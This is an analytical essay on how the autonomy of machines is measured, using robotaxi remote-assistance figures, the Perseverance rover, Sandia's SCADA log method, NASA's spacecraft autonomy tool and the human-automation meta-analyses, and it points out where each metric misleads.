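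About 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle, but by March 2026 the share was about 6 percent. Motional credits improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid objects. Because the figures are shares of interactions, they do not show whether the total number fell or rose. For example, 100 interactions in 2022 would have included about 90 for obstacles and 10 for other reasons. If the number for other reasons had stayed at 10 over the same distance, the total in March 2026 would have been about 11. If it had grown to 100, the total would have been about 106.

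Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on its share of time with human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any moment, and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving over four million miles a week. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, four million miles takes about 267,000 hours. Even if every agent were always busy, helping one car at a time, the cars would have help for at most about 4.4 percent of their driving time. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the limit would be about 7 percent. The true share must be lower, since the agents spend part of their shifts waiting for requests.

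This limit barely constrains how often the cars request help. Waymo's letter describes the typical interaction as lasting only seconds. At ten seconds each, 11,760 hours is enough time for about 4.2 million interactions, or roughly one per mile. The staffing figures are also consistent with a much lower rate, such as one request per thousand miles.

The letters give more detail about what remote staff can do. Staff at Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro can advise the vehicle or approve a plan but cannot drive it. Waymo describes its remote assistance the same way, but it has a tool that would let a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

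If intervention means control, as Yanco and Drury define it, most of these fleets score 100 percent however often their vehicles ask for advice, so the frequency that Markey wanted could not affect their ratings. Tesla's robotaxis would score slightly less if anyone has ever driven one remotely. Markey's office evidently counted support as intervention, since it wrote in its report that cars that often need guidance "still rely heavily on human intervention" even when nobody is steering them remotely. By that standard, a car that asks for guidance every mile is less autonomous than one that asks every hundred miles. Yanco and Drury set a precedent for this broader reading when they put intervention at 25 percent for Wheelesley, even though its user gave only high-level directions and left the detailed steering to the machine.

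Neither the duration nor the frequency of human help measures how much depended on it. Markey's report cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An answer like that may take only a few seconds, a tiny share of the driving time, but it affected whether the car stopped for children. Waymo's remote agents also check whether a cabin is clean, and an analyst who counts sessions gives both jobs the same weight.

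The incident is also relevant to all seven companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. If a vehicle always did so, its owner could argue that advice is merely a convenience and should not count against its autonomy. One failure is enough to reject an argument that depends on the safeguard always working, though it does not show how often the safeguard works.

A truck's neglect tolerance depends on the threshold of performance. Aurora says in its letter that a truck should still be safe if nobody answers its request, because it would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If the threshold is safety, the truck can be left alone indefinitely, but if the truck must keep moving towards its destination, its neglect time ends when it pulls off to wait. Markey's report treats such stops as evidence that the vehicles depend on people, while the companies treat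 them as evidence that the vehicles do not, because the two apply different thresholds.

### Perseverance rated by distance

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. According to NASA, its navigation software assessed the ground for about 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Mars year (687 Earth days). This figure is a share of distance and covers only ground assessment, so it is narrower than "88 percent autonomous" suggests.

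For a drive with autonomous navigation, planners on Earth choose a series of waypoints for the rover to pass through. The rover photographs the ground ahead, maps the hazards and picks its own path from one waypoint to the next. For the remaining 12 percent or so of the distance, people judged from images that the ground was safe before the rover set off.

Nobody could steer the rover by joystick in either case, because a radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, and more than ten for much of the year. In 2004, Yanco and Drury described the Mars Rover, then an earlier generation of machine, as largely autonomous and noted that it and its controllers worked at different times. By their measure, Perseverance would score close to 100 percent on every drive, including those on which it followed a path that people had fully planned. The 88 percent figure is more useful because it separates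 the two kinds of drive. It still depends on the terrain and on the planners, who decide when to use the software, so a rover with the same software on rougher ground could have a lower share.

On 8 and 10 December 2025 Perseverance made two drives for which a generative AI model had chosen the waypoints. The model worked from images taken from orbit and from data on the slope of the ground. Engineers then tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them to Mars. Divided into the four stages, the work compares with an ordinary autonomous drive as follows:

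| Stage | Ordinary drive with autonomous navigation | Drives of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Spacecraft in orbit and the rover take the images | The same |
| Analysing it | People study the route for hazards; the rover maps the ground just ahead | The model studies the route for hazards; the rover maps the ground just ahead |
| Deciding | People choose the waypoints; the rover chooses the path between them | The model chooses the waypoints and people check them; the rover chooses the path between them |
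| Acting | The rover drives | The same |

The machines took over much of the analysis and decision-making, although people still chose the rover's destination and could have rejected the plan. The share of distance doesn't reflect this change, because metres count as autonomous navigation if the rover assesses the ground between waypoints itself, whether a person or a model chose the waypoints. A share based on the planners' working hours might have reflected it, if checking the model's route took them less time than planning one.

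## An electricity grid rated from its control-room logs

Control-room logs already record much of what people and machines do, so an analyst can calculate a machine share without timing anyone or weighting tasks. Haass and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, developed a way to do this for distribution grids, the local networks that carry electricity to homes and businesses. Utilities were automating these grids quickly, and little was known about the effect on operators.

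The log comes from a utility's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. It records events such as a switch opening, a voltage passing a limit or an operator giving a command. The machine share is the number of machine actions in the log divided by the number of all actions, calculated over a short moving window. Haass and colleagues call this ratio a level of automation, although it is not a rank on a scale like Sheridan and Verplank's.

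### From log entries to a percentage

The method has five steps:

1. List the system's functions. For a distribution grid these include delivering power, locating and isolating faults, and restoring service.
2. List the points where operators and the system interact, and note which functions each one supports. Label each as mainly for processing information or mainly for controlling equipment.
3. Interview operators and engineers to find out which words in the log indicate an action by a person or by a machine, and sort those words into the four stages of Parasuraman's model.
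4. For each stage, mark all the actions on one timeline and the machine actions alone on another.
5. Move a window along both timelines, average the number of actions inside it, and divide the machine average by the average for all actions.

The example keywords that Haass and colleagues took from their partner utility's log look like this, slightly simplified:

| Who acts | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
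|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, on its own | Remote unit on or off line | Low limit exceeded | None | Device changed state |
| Machine, after an operator's command | None | None | None | Control succeeded |
| Operator | None | Operator control; note added | None | Operator control |

The method's main advantage is that two analysts who use the same log, keywords and settings will get the same curve. It is also quicker than DofA because it avoids a full task analysis. And it gives a share for every moment, while DofA stays the same until somebody reassigns a task or a controller fails.

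The settings do matter, though. Burnham, Hannigan and Reno (2015), in *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-Making (IGRID)*, a set of slides from the same project, list three of them: the size of the window, the duration assigned to each action, and the sampling rate. Suppose operators act at 11:45, 11:50 and 12:08, and machines act at 12:01, 12:03 and 12:04. If each action counts as an instant, the share at 12:10 depends on how far back the window reaches:

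| Window ending at 12:10 | Machine actions | All actions | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 6 | 50% |

### Thirty-one days and a snowstorm

A distribution utility in the north-eastern United States supplied 31 days of logs. Haass and colleagues could not work out from the entries how long each action took, so they assigned five minutes to every action and used a ten-minute window. A breaker trip that takes a fraction of a second therefore counts as much as a switching operation that an operator spent half an hour planning.

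The logs lacked the entries needed to measure two of the four stages, acquiring information and deciding. The researchers calculated a single curve from all the available data, rather than a separate curve for each stage and function.

The curve was high and stable from day 4 to day 9, when a strong snowstorm caused widespread damage and power cuts. From then on the share swung frequently between low and high values, as automatic equipment isolated faults and operators responded to alarms and worked to restore power. *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, the project's final report (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016), places the storm in Vermont. A single rating for the month would have hidden these swings, which a utility probably most needs to know about when planning its staffing.

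Reducing such a curve to one figure also requires choosing how to weight the hours. If a day has 23 quiet hours, each with ten machine actions and no human ones, and one stormy hour with 100 of each, the average of the 24 hourly shares is about 98 percent. Dividing the day's machine actions by all its actions gives 330 ÷ 430, or about 77 percent. The first method weights every hour equally, even though nearly half of the day's actions occur in the stormy hour.

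Haass and colleagues also followed a single power cut. It began with the failure of a recloser, a breaker that can open when it detects a fault and close again by itself. A device upstream opened automatically, so the machine share started at 100 percent. Operators later carried out two remote switching operations, and service was back about two and a quarter hours after the failure. The share was zero at the start of each operation, then climbed to 100 percent because the grid's new arrangement set off automatic alarms.

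At those moments, the equipment was reacting to a change an operator had made to the grid, not taking over the restoration. Human work can therefore raise the share, so it is risky to read the curve as a record of who was in control.

The curve is also a doubtful guide to workload, because the share depends on machine activity as well as human activity. Haass and colleagues suggest that operators are likely to be busier when the share approaches zero, and more prone to distraction or complacency when it is routinely high. That may often be true, but if an operator gives one command in ten minutes and nothing else happens, the share is zero. If the operator gives ten commands in the same time during a storm while the equipment makes 190 entries, the share is 95 percent. The number of human actions in the window would be a better indicator, and an analyst can get it by subtracting one timeline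 from the other.

### Counting small actions

Every action on the keyword list counts equally, however little it does. Suppose a log contains 95 automatic reports of a switch's position and five operator commands. The machine share is 95 percent, even if the five commands determined which streets got power back. If the utility then sets its equipment to report twice as often, the share rises to 190 ÷ 195, or about 97 percent, without any further automation.

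Small human actions can distort the share in the other direction. The fuller keyword table in Burnham, Hannigan and Reno's slides counts acknowledging an alarm as an operator action. If the 95 reports were alarms and the operator had to acknowledge each one, the log would contain 100 human actions and 95 machine actions, a machine share of 49 percent. An analyst who didn't count acknowledgements would still get 95 percent from the same log.

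*Detection of Undesired Events on Real-World SCADA Power System through Process Monitoring*, by Hossain, Hossain and Narman, examines a power transmission utility's log for May 2018 for signs of malicious activity. The log had 5,758,500 entries, or more than two per second, and the same patterns recurred because the system polled its substations at regular intervals. Even if the operators had given 1,000 commands a day, those commands would have made up only about half a percent of the entries.

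The keywords in the Sandia method can exclude routine polling, which should prevent the worst of this inflation. But choosing the keywords amounts to giving some log entries a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Analysts don't have to measure these weights, which saves work, but they still have to justify them. Comparing two utilities is even harder, because their software may use different words and record different amounts of detail.

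How an analyst classifies the entry "control succeeded" can greatly change the machine's share. The table lists it as a machine entry, but the machine logs it only after an operator's command. If it counts as a machine action, each successful remote command produces one human entry and one machine entry, so the machine's share could be 50 percent even when an operator does all the switching from a desk. Hossain and colleagues distinguish entries that come directly from a user's action from those that result from earlier events. An analyst could do the same and credit the resulting entries to whoever started them, but these entries contain no user information, so the analyst would often have to infer the connection from their timing.

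Some human work hardly appears in the log. Operators speak to field crews by phone and radio, and crews operate some switches by hand. A keyword search would find a phone call only if the operator added a note about it.

### Four shares as a vector

Haass and colleagues proposed a more detailed rating for systems whose logs cover all four stages. Each function gets four machine shares, one per stage, which form a four-dimensional vector. The analyst adds the vectors for all the functions to get a vector for the whole system.

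They describe the direction of a vector by its direction cosines. To find the cosine for a stage, the analyst divides the share in that stage by the length of the vector:

cosine for stage 1 = s₁ ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

Here *s₁* to *s₄* are the shares in the four stages, written as fractions. Three invented functions, with the stages in the usual order, give these results:

| Function | Machine shares | Length | Direction cosines |
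|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.15, 0.15 |

A and B have identical cosines, although people do 80 percent of the work in A and 10 percent in B. The cosines describe how automation is spread across the stages, not how much of it there is. Haass and colleagues present them as a description of allocation, but a reader could easily mistake a cosine of 0.5 for a machine share of 50 percent. The four cosines do not add up to one, although their squares do.

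The length of the vector reflects the amount of automation, but it can't replace the four shares either. A machine that does all of one stage and none of the others has a vector of length 1, and so does a machine that does half of every stage. Adding up the functions also brings back the problem of weights, because an analyst who splits fault isolation into two functions with the same shares doubles its influence on the total.

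Unmeasured stages are a further problem. Suppose the machine share is 0.9 in both analysing and acting, and the analyst enters zero for the two stages without usable data. The cosines are then 0, 0.71, 0 and 0.71, as if people gathered all the information, when remote sensors gather much of it. The 31 days of logs therefore could not have supported a four-stage vector.

### Decisions that leave no entry

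The gap in acquiring information looks easier to fill than the gap in deciding. The fuller keyword table in the 2015 slides has entries for acquiring information by both people and machines, such as an operator's command for a device to report its state, but its column for deciding is still empty. A log can show that an operator opened a switch, but not whether the operator or a computer chose that switch.

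An experiment in the final report suggests how much this could matter. Six operators from Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility, restored power in five simulated outages. In three of them, the software could suggest a plan for isolating the fault and rerouting power. Burnham and colleagues report that in most cases the operators used the plan as a guide for switching manually.

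An operator who carries out the computer's plan by hand makes the same "operator control" entries as one who worked out the plan alone. The computer's share of the commands is zero in both cases, even though it may have done most of the deciding in the first. Six operators are too few to show how common this is, and they had only recently trained on the software. They also said in interviews that trust in automation would be an issue, so the habit may change.

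Because of an error in the experiment, the software offered one operator a plan meant for a different outage, with switching at an unrelated location. The operator followed it and took several minutes to notice the mismatch. If the log had recorded who proposed and approved each plan, an analyst could have distinguished this from a mistake the operator had made alone.

Haass and colleagues recommended that researchers work with the makers of control systems to record more of this information. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room log that records some of it. The log contains the setting an AI system suggested, the setting the person chose, and the difference between them. An analyst could use these to calculate how often the person followed the advice. That rate would not be the machine's share of the decisions, since an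 experienced operator might have chosen the same setting without advice.

### Later uses of plant logs

Other researchers have used logs from industrial plants to study what operators do, without calculating a machine share. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues describe a tool developed at the engineering company ABB that finds manual interventions in a plant's records and shows their number and duration. They wanted to turn operators' past solutions into step-by-step guides, and tested their approaches on six months of data from a medium-sized power plant that generates about 80 million events a year.

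The ABB tool groups actions that occur close together into a single episode. The 20 commands an operator needs to restart a pump can then count as one intervention, which makes the count of human actions less inflated. The count still depends on how close together the user decides the actions must be. The durations may be more useful than the counts, because an analyst could use them to calculate the share of time without intervention, as Yanco and Drury did for robots, without assuming that every action takes five minutes.

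In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) took measurements of this kind from the logs of a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants. They used these measurements, such as the time between a fault and the operator switching a valve from automatic to manual control, to predict whether operators would respond correctly to alarms. They also point out that real plants record manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and that the way plants record the data can make it hard to learn anything meaningful about behaviour. The quality of the logs had also been an obstacle in the Sandia study ten years earlier.

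Ordinary logs are especially poor at recording decisions to do nothing. An operator who examines an alarm and correctly leaves the plant alone may log only an acknowledgement. *OperAItor* (2026) describes an AI agent for chemical plants that writes a plan of up to three commands with a justification, and one of the permitted commands is to take no action. A plant that stored these plans would have a record of the agent's decisions, including decisions not to act.

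Such a record would be useful for investigating an accident, but counting its entries would inflate the machine's share of decisions. Suppose the agent writes a plan every minute for an hour and chooses to do nothing in 59 of the 60 plans. A supervisor reads them all and overrules the only one that would have changed anything. The log then contains 60 machine decisions and one human decision, which gives the machine a 98 percent share even though the supervisor had the final say on the only proposed change to the plant.

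## NASA's spacecraft planner rated stage by stage

When designers decide how much of a new system's work its computer should do, they don't yet have logs to count or operators to time. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center faced this problem in the early 2000s with software that would plan a crewed spacecraft's flight and change the plan if something went wrong. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a September 2003 conference paper by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, describes the tool they made for this decision, which gives each function of the software a level of autonomy from 1 to 8.

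The software was a prototype called SMART (Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool). The team was developing it for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned vehicle that would carry crews but also had to be able to reach orbit empty as a rescue craft. On Apollo and the Shuttle, flight controllers on the ground made most of the decisions.

Existing tests of autonomy, such as obstacle courses and strategy games, rated finished machines, and the literature seemed to treat complete autonomy as the goal. Proud and colleagues wanted to know how autonomous each function should be, so their levels are design recommendations rather than measurements of what a machine has done.

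### Eight levels in four columns

The team began with Sheridan's ten-level scale and noticed that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes a decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how it is carried out. Parasuraman's four-stage model separates the two, so they adopted its stages. They named the stages observe, orient, decide and act after the OODA loop, a model of how fighter pilots make decisions that Colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. Orienting means analysing the data and listing options, and deciding means ranking those options.

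Each stage has its own scale. Five of the eight levels, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person gathers and monitors all data | Person does all the analysis | Person ranks the options without help | Only the person can carry out the decision |
| 3 | Computer gathers and shows everything; person is the main monitor | Computer does most of the analysis; person interprets it | Both rank the options; the person's ranking has priority | Computer acts once the person approves |
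| 5 | Computer filters the data before showing it | Computer analyses and interprets; person follows in case of trouble | Computer ranks the options and shows all results, with reasons | Computer acts unless the person vetoes within a time that depends on the situation |
| 7 | Computer shows only that it is running | Computer shows its result only in situations specified in advance | Computer shows a few ranked options, without reasons | Computer acts, informs the person only if the situation requires it, and allows an override afterwards |
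| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts and allows no human interaction |

The person leads at levels 1 and 2, and the computer works with the person at levels 3 to 5. From level 6 up, the computer works independently, and at higher levels the person has less information and less power to override it.

Even if SMART's level for acting was 8, it would take no action on a normal flight, because separate guidance software keeps the vehicle on its programmed course. SMART would go through all four stages only if it detected or predicted a problem.

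### Why level 5 is not 62.5 percent

These levels, like Sheridan and Verplank's, are only ranks, so their numbers don't measure the share of the work the computer does. Dividing 5 by 8 gives 62.5 percent for level 5, but the same method gives 12.5 percent for level 1, where the computer does nothing. Counting from zero fixes level 1 and puts level 5 at 4 ÷ 7, or about 57 percent, which is still not a measurement.

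As on the older scale, the computer's share of the work can reach its maximum well before the top level. In the column for deciding, the computer does all the ranking from level 5 up to level 8, the highest.

A 5 in one column is not equivalent to a 5 in another. Proud and colleagues tried to keep the size of the steps fairly consistent across the columns, but they warn that a 5 for acting does not have the same costs, training requirements or other assumptions as a 5 for orienting. The difference is clearest between observing and acting. At level 5 for acting, the person can still stop the computer before it does anything, while at level 5 for observing, the computer has already removed some of the data by the time the person looks.

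Proud and colleagues sometimes treat the levels as quantities rather than ranks. Their tool produces figures to two decimal places, and they suggest averaging the results of several users to reduce bias. If one engineer recommends level 3 for acting and another recommends level 7, the average is level 5, which gives a person limited time to veto the computer's action. Neither engineer recommended that design, and it is halfway between their recommendations only if the steps between levels are all equal.

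### Trust, cost and benefit

To find the level for a function, engineers fill in a questionnaire. The version for the deciding stage has 35 questions, most answered on a five-point scale. A spreadsheet weights the answers and converts them into levels.

The first version of the tool produced a single level, which hid a conflict between trust and cost. Operators may distrust a system that would save money, or completely trust one that costs more than it is worth. The team therefore split the questionnaire in half. One part gives the highest level that people would trust, and the other gives the level with the best ratio of cost to benefit. The tool recommends the lower of the two.

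The trust questions include how likely an unforeseen situation is and how easily a person could understand how the function works. Simple if-then rules score better on the second question than a neural network does. Another question is how much a person would have to guess at what the computer "really meant". The example is an emergency landing during ascent. The data show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the computer ranks Morón, in Spain, as the best landing site. A person knows that the engine will keep running until then and that the secondary engines will then add thrust, so Zaragoza is the better choice. The computer switches to Zaragoza only when the engine has stopped.

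The other half covers matters such as the number of lines of code, the amount of testing, the time available for the decision, the danger to the crew, and how boring the function is, since bored people make more mistakes. In both halves, a high answer favours more automation on some questions and less on others, which makes it harder to fill in the form to get a desired result.

If trust sets the lower limit, designers can accept it or try to raise it through test projects and education. If cost and benefit set the lower limit, designers can look for a cheaper design or a greater benefit.

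The team had not yet calibrated the spreadsheet, so an output of 5 might not correspond to the description of level 5. Proud and colleagues say that the outputs mainly show which functions tend towards more automation than others. The lack of calibration also affects the rule of taking the lower limit. If the trust scores were half a level too low, trust would appear to be the obstacle for some functions where the real obstacle was cost.

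### The ratings of 137 functions

Proud and colleagues list the results for 137 functions of SMART. Four of them cover a single emergency, an abort while the vehicle is still on the launch pad:

| Function | Trust limit | Cost and benefit limit | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the pad (observe) | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluate the need to abort (orient) | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide whether to abort (decide) | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
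| Carry out the abort (act) | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

Taken at face value, the ratings mean the computer would highlight the important data but hide none, do the evaluation and ranking itself, and carry out the abort without waiting for approval. A single level could not describe this combination.

The averages for the whole list, by phase of flight, are:

| Phase | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
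|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 4.00 | 5.27 | 4.88 | 5.51 |
| Ascent | 4.00 | 5.73 | 5.67 | 5.91 |
| Orbit | 4.00 | 4.51 | 3.97 | No functions |
| Entry | 3.96 | 4.75 | 4.12 | 4.92 |

Proud and colleagues report that functions tend to have higher levels during ascent, when people have little time to decide, and the average levels are consistent with this. Of the two limits, trust sets the recommended level for 21 of the 23 ascent functions, while cost and benefit set it for 23 of the 33 orbit functions. This difference is plausible because a computer's speed is worth more during ascent than in orbit, where people have time to think.

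They also say that deciding tends to be the least autonomous stage in every phase, and attribute this to NASA's long habit of leaving decisions to people. But in the figures, observing has a lower average than deciding in every phase except orbit, where the two differ by only 0.03.

The trust limit is exactly 4.00 for 29 of the 30 observing functions, which suggests a cap in the scoring rather than 29 separate judgements. Orienting seems to have a cap too, since 13 of its 54 functions have a trust limit of exactly 6.00 and none has a higher one. These are the highest levels for each stage at which the person still sees everything. If the caps were deliberate, they make sense for a crewed spacecraft, but they also mean that part of the difference between the columns was built into the tool.

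### The later version, FLOAAT

NASA later renamed the tool the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, or FLOAAT. *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions* (Hart, 2007) describes a version with two sets of scales. The automation scales still have eight levels and cover how work is divided between people and computers. The autonomy scales have five levels and cover how work is divided between the spacecraft and the ground.

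In this vocabulary, the crew is part of the spacecraft. If astronauts do everything by hand without help from Earth, the autonomy level is 5 and the automation level is 1. Most models that compute machine shares would rate the same flight as not autonomous at all. The 2003 paper used "autonomy" for what FLOAAT calls automation, but warned that the word was "dangerous" because people take it to mean complete computer responsibility.

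In 2005 NASA used FLOAAT in a study of rendezvous and docking for the Crew Exploration Vehicle, a new spacecraft intended for the space station, the Moon and eventually Mars. The study produced 21 requirements, each stating who had authority over a decision. It also recorded the levels at which people and computers already did the same work on Shuttle and station missions, so the designers could see how large a change they were proposing.

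Hart tested the recommendations by programming two of the rendezvous functions at the recommended levels. One calculated how late an engine burn could start, and the other checked whether the spacecraft was in an acceptable position to begin its final approach. He used fuzzy logic, which lets a program use graded categories such as "precise" and "degraded" instead of sharp limits. He concluded that the levels were "reasonably accurate". The test gives modest support for the recommendations, because he had helped to create the original tool and tested only two functions. A working prototype also shows that a level is feasible, but doesn't by itself show that a lower or higher level would be worse.

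Operators may also use a system at a different level of autonomy than it was designed for. According to Hart, the space station had many automated functions that were difficult and costly to modify, so its operators disabled or worked around many of them.

### Ranking two stage profiles

Some pairs of systems are easy to rank from their stage profiles. If one system rates at least as high as another in every stage, and higher in at least one, it has more automation. This rule compares each stage only with the same stage in the other system, so it works with NASA's levels even though the steps may be unequal and a 5 means different things in different stages.

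The rule leaves many pairs unranked. NASA's scales allow 4,096 profiles (8 × 8 × 8 × 8), and if two are picked at random, one ranks above the other only about a fifth of the time. The rule could probably rank a larger share of pairs of real systems, because a designer who automates one stage heavily often automates the others too.

Two invented systems show what happens when the rule fails. Suppose that somebody has managed to measure real machine shares in each stage:

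| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 62.5% |

A is ahead in three stages and B is ahead in deciding. A has the higher plain average, but that average gives each stage a quarter of the weight, which is a choice like any other. If *w* is the weight of deciding and the other three stages share the rest equally, the scores are:

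A = 20w + 86.7 × (1 − w)

B = 70w + 60 × (1 − w)

A scores higher than B when *w* is below about 0.35, and lower when *w* is above that. If deciding gets half the weight, A scores about 53 percent and B scores 65 percent.

The weight that deciding needs for B to overtake A changes if the other stages do not share the rest equally. It is about 29 percent if all the rest goes to analysing, where A's lead is smallest, and 37.5 percent if it all goes to acting.

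Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the type of average used. An analyst who thinks a machine can't finish a job alone if it is weak at any stage might use the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low values than the ordinary average. Multiplying the four shares and taking the fourth root gives 60 percent for A and about 62 percent for B, so B ranks higher without any extra weight on deciding.

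Averages are even less reliable for ranks than for percentages. Suppose system X has NASA levels of 6, 6, 3 and 6, and system Y has 5 in every stage. X averages 5.25 and Y averages 5. If level 6 is actually half a step above level 5, X's average falls to about 4.9, below Y's, although the order of the levels hasn't changed. An analyst would have to measure the distances between levels before trusting either result.

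### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

One reason to rank systems is to predict how well people will work with them. Christopher Wickens, who co-authored the four-stage model, and three colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOAs).

The reviewers counted a system as having a higher DOA if it had a higher level within a stage, automated a later stage, or did both. This ranks more pairs than the stage-by-stage rule does. If one system automates only analysing and another automates only deciding to the same level, the stage-by-stage rule cannot rank them because each is higher in one stage. The second has the higher DOA because deciding comes later. The reviewers acknowledged that they could not rank a high level in an early stage against a low level in a late one, and none of the 18 experiments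 required them to. DOA therefore cannot rank A against B.

The reviewers ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment and then ranked the results, treating two results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation between orderings. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no relationship. The averages were:

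| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with DOA |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Some experiments measured it by asking participants questions. In others, the reviewers inferred it from mistakes such as following wrong advice.

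The first and strongest result is that more automation usually improved performance as long as the automation worked. When it failed, more automation tended to make performance worse, though this result is based on fewer experiments. Wickens (2021), in the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this pattern to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder.

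The evidence on workload is weaker than the reviewers suggest. They report a p-value of about 0.05, but the t value they give for the 12 experiments, −1.28, corresponds to a p-value above 0.10. The results also conflict, with workload falling in six experiments, rising in two and showing no relationship in four. The effect on situation awareness is barely significant, and Wickens himself calls it weak and notes that the correlation does not prove causation.

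### The line between analysing and choosing

The reviewers thought the most important step was from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. They attributed this to people keeping track of the situation when they choose actions themselves, which leaves them better prepared to take over.

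The −0.90 figure calls for caution. It seems to come from only two of the six experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, because the other four did not measure how people performed the main task after the automation failed. Members of the review team had run both of the experiments used.

In the same talk, Wickens describes a more direct test, an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Participants moved the arm by hand alone, with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The line helped them analyse the situation, while the autopilot took over deciding and acting. Everything worked in the first six trials, but the seventh used wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table.

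When the coordinates were correct, the line improved speed and accuracy, and the autopilot improved them further. When the coordinates were wrong, people using the autopilot did worst, while people using the line did almost as well as those working by hand.

If an analyst wants to predict how people will cope with a failure, this is a reason to give deciding a large weight. System B might then rank above system A. But neither the meta-analysis nor the robotic-arm experiment shows whether the weight should be 30 percent or 40, and the ranking of A and B reverses between those two figures. The right weight might also be different for predicting routine performance.

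The stage profile also leaves out what the person can see. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid worked perfectly at first, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a conflict with another aircraft. Performance dropped sharply at this first failure, but much less among participants who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes. The aid did the same share of the decision-making in both groups, so a percentage of the work would not reflect the difference. NASA's scale might, because its levels partly depend on what the computer shows.

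### The dispute over levels

The engineer David Kaber, who had spent years developing levels of automation, criticised the research on them in a 2018 special issue of a journal. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises his argument that a list of levels is not enough for detailed design. He argued that designers also need descriptions of how each level affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He illustrated this by adding such descriptions to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving.

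EE World, a trade outlet for engineers, lists other criticisms from his article, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. Kaber nevertheless wanted to improve the levels rather than abandon them. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that he found levels "handy" and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement.

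Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that both simplifying and elaborating the DOA model could meet some of these concerns. Kaber later summarized the reply as saying, among other points, that DOA emerges from the combination of stages and levels, and that the model has to account for sudden changes in how people respond. One such change could occur between analysing and choosing, which would be a reason not to treat automation as a smooth scale on which each extra point has the same effect.

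Thomas Sheridan, who helped create the original ten levels and the four-stage model, was more pessimistic about a science of function allocation. In a passage quoted by EE World, he wrote that it "may be an unachievable objective" and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. His view is compatible with using levels to describe a design, but much harder to reconcile with a formula for choosing the level.

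Jamieson and Skraaning made the strongest criticism, writing that the whole approach was "approaching a crisis". Their main evidence came from the 2014 meta-analysis. Only four of its 18 experiments used non-students, and one of those four used military personnel working outside their expertise. In the four experiments, the correlations between degree of automation and routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1.

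They also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. They found no relationship between DOA and either routine performance or workload, and situation awareness rose rather than fell as automation increased. They concluded that the meta-analysis might support predictions about simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but not about complex workplaces.

This is a good reason not to apply the averages directly to a spacecraft or a power station, but it is weaker evidence that DOA has no effect there. A correlation of zero can mean only that no difference reached statistical significance, which is more likely with few participants. Only one of the five experiments measured performance on the main task after a failure, so the claim that higher DOA makes failures worse has hardly been tested on professionals. In the air traffic experiment, experienced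 people performed much worse at the first failure, but the experiment did not compare the failure of an aid for analysing with the failure of an aid for deciding.

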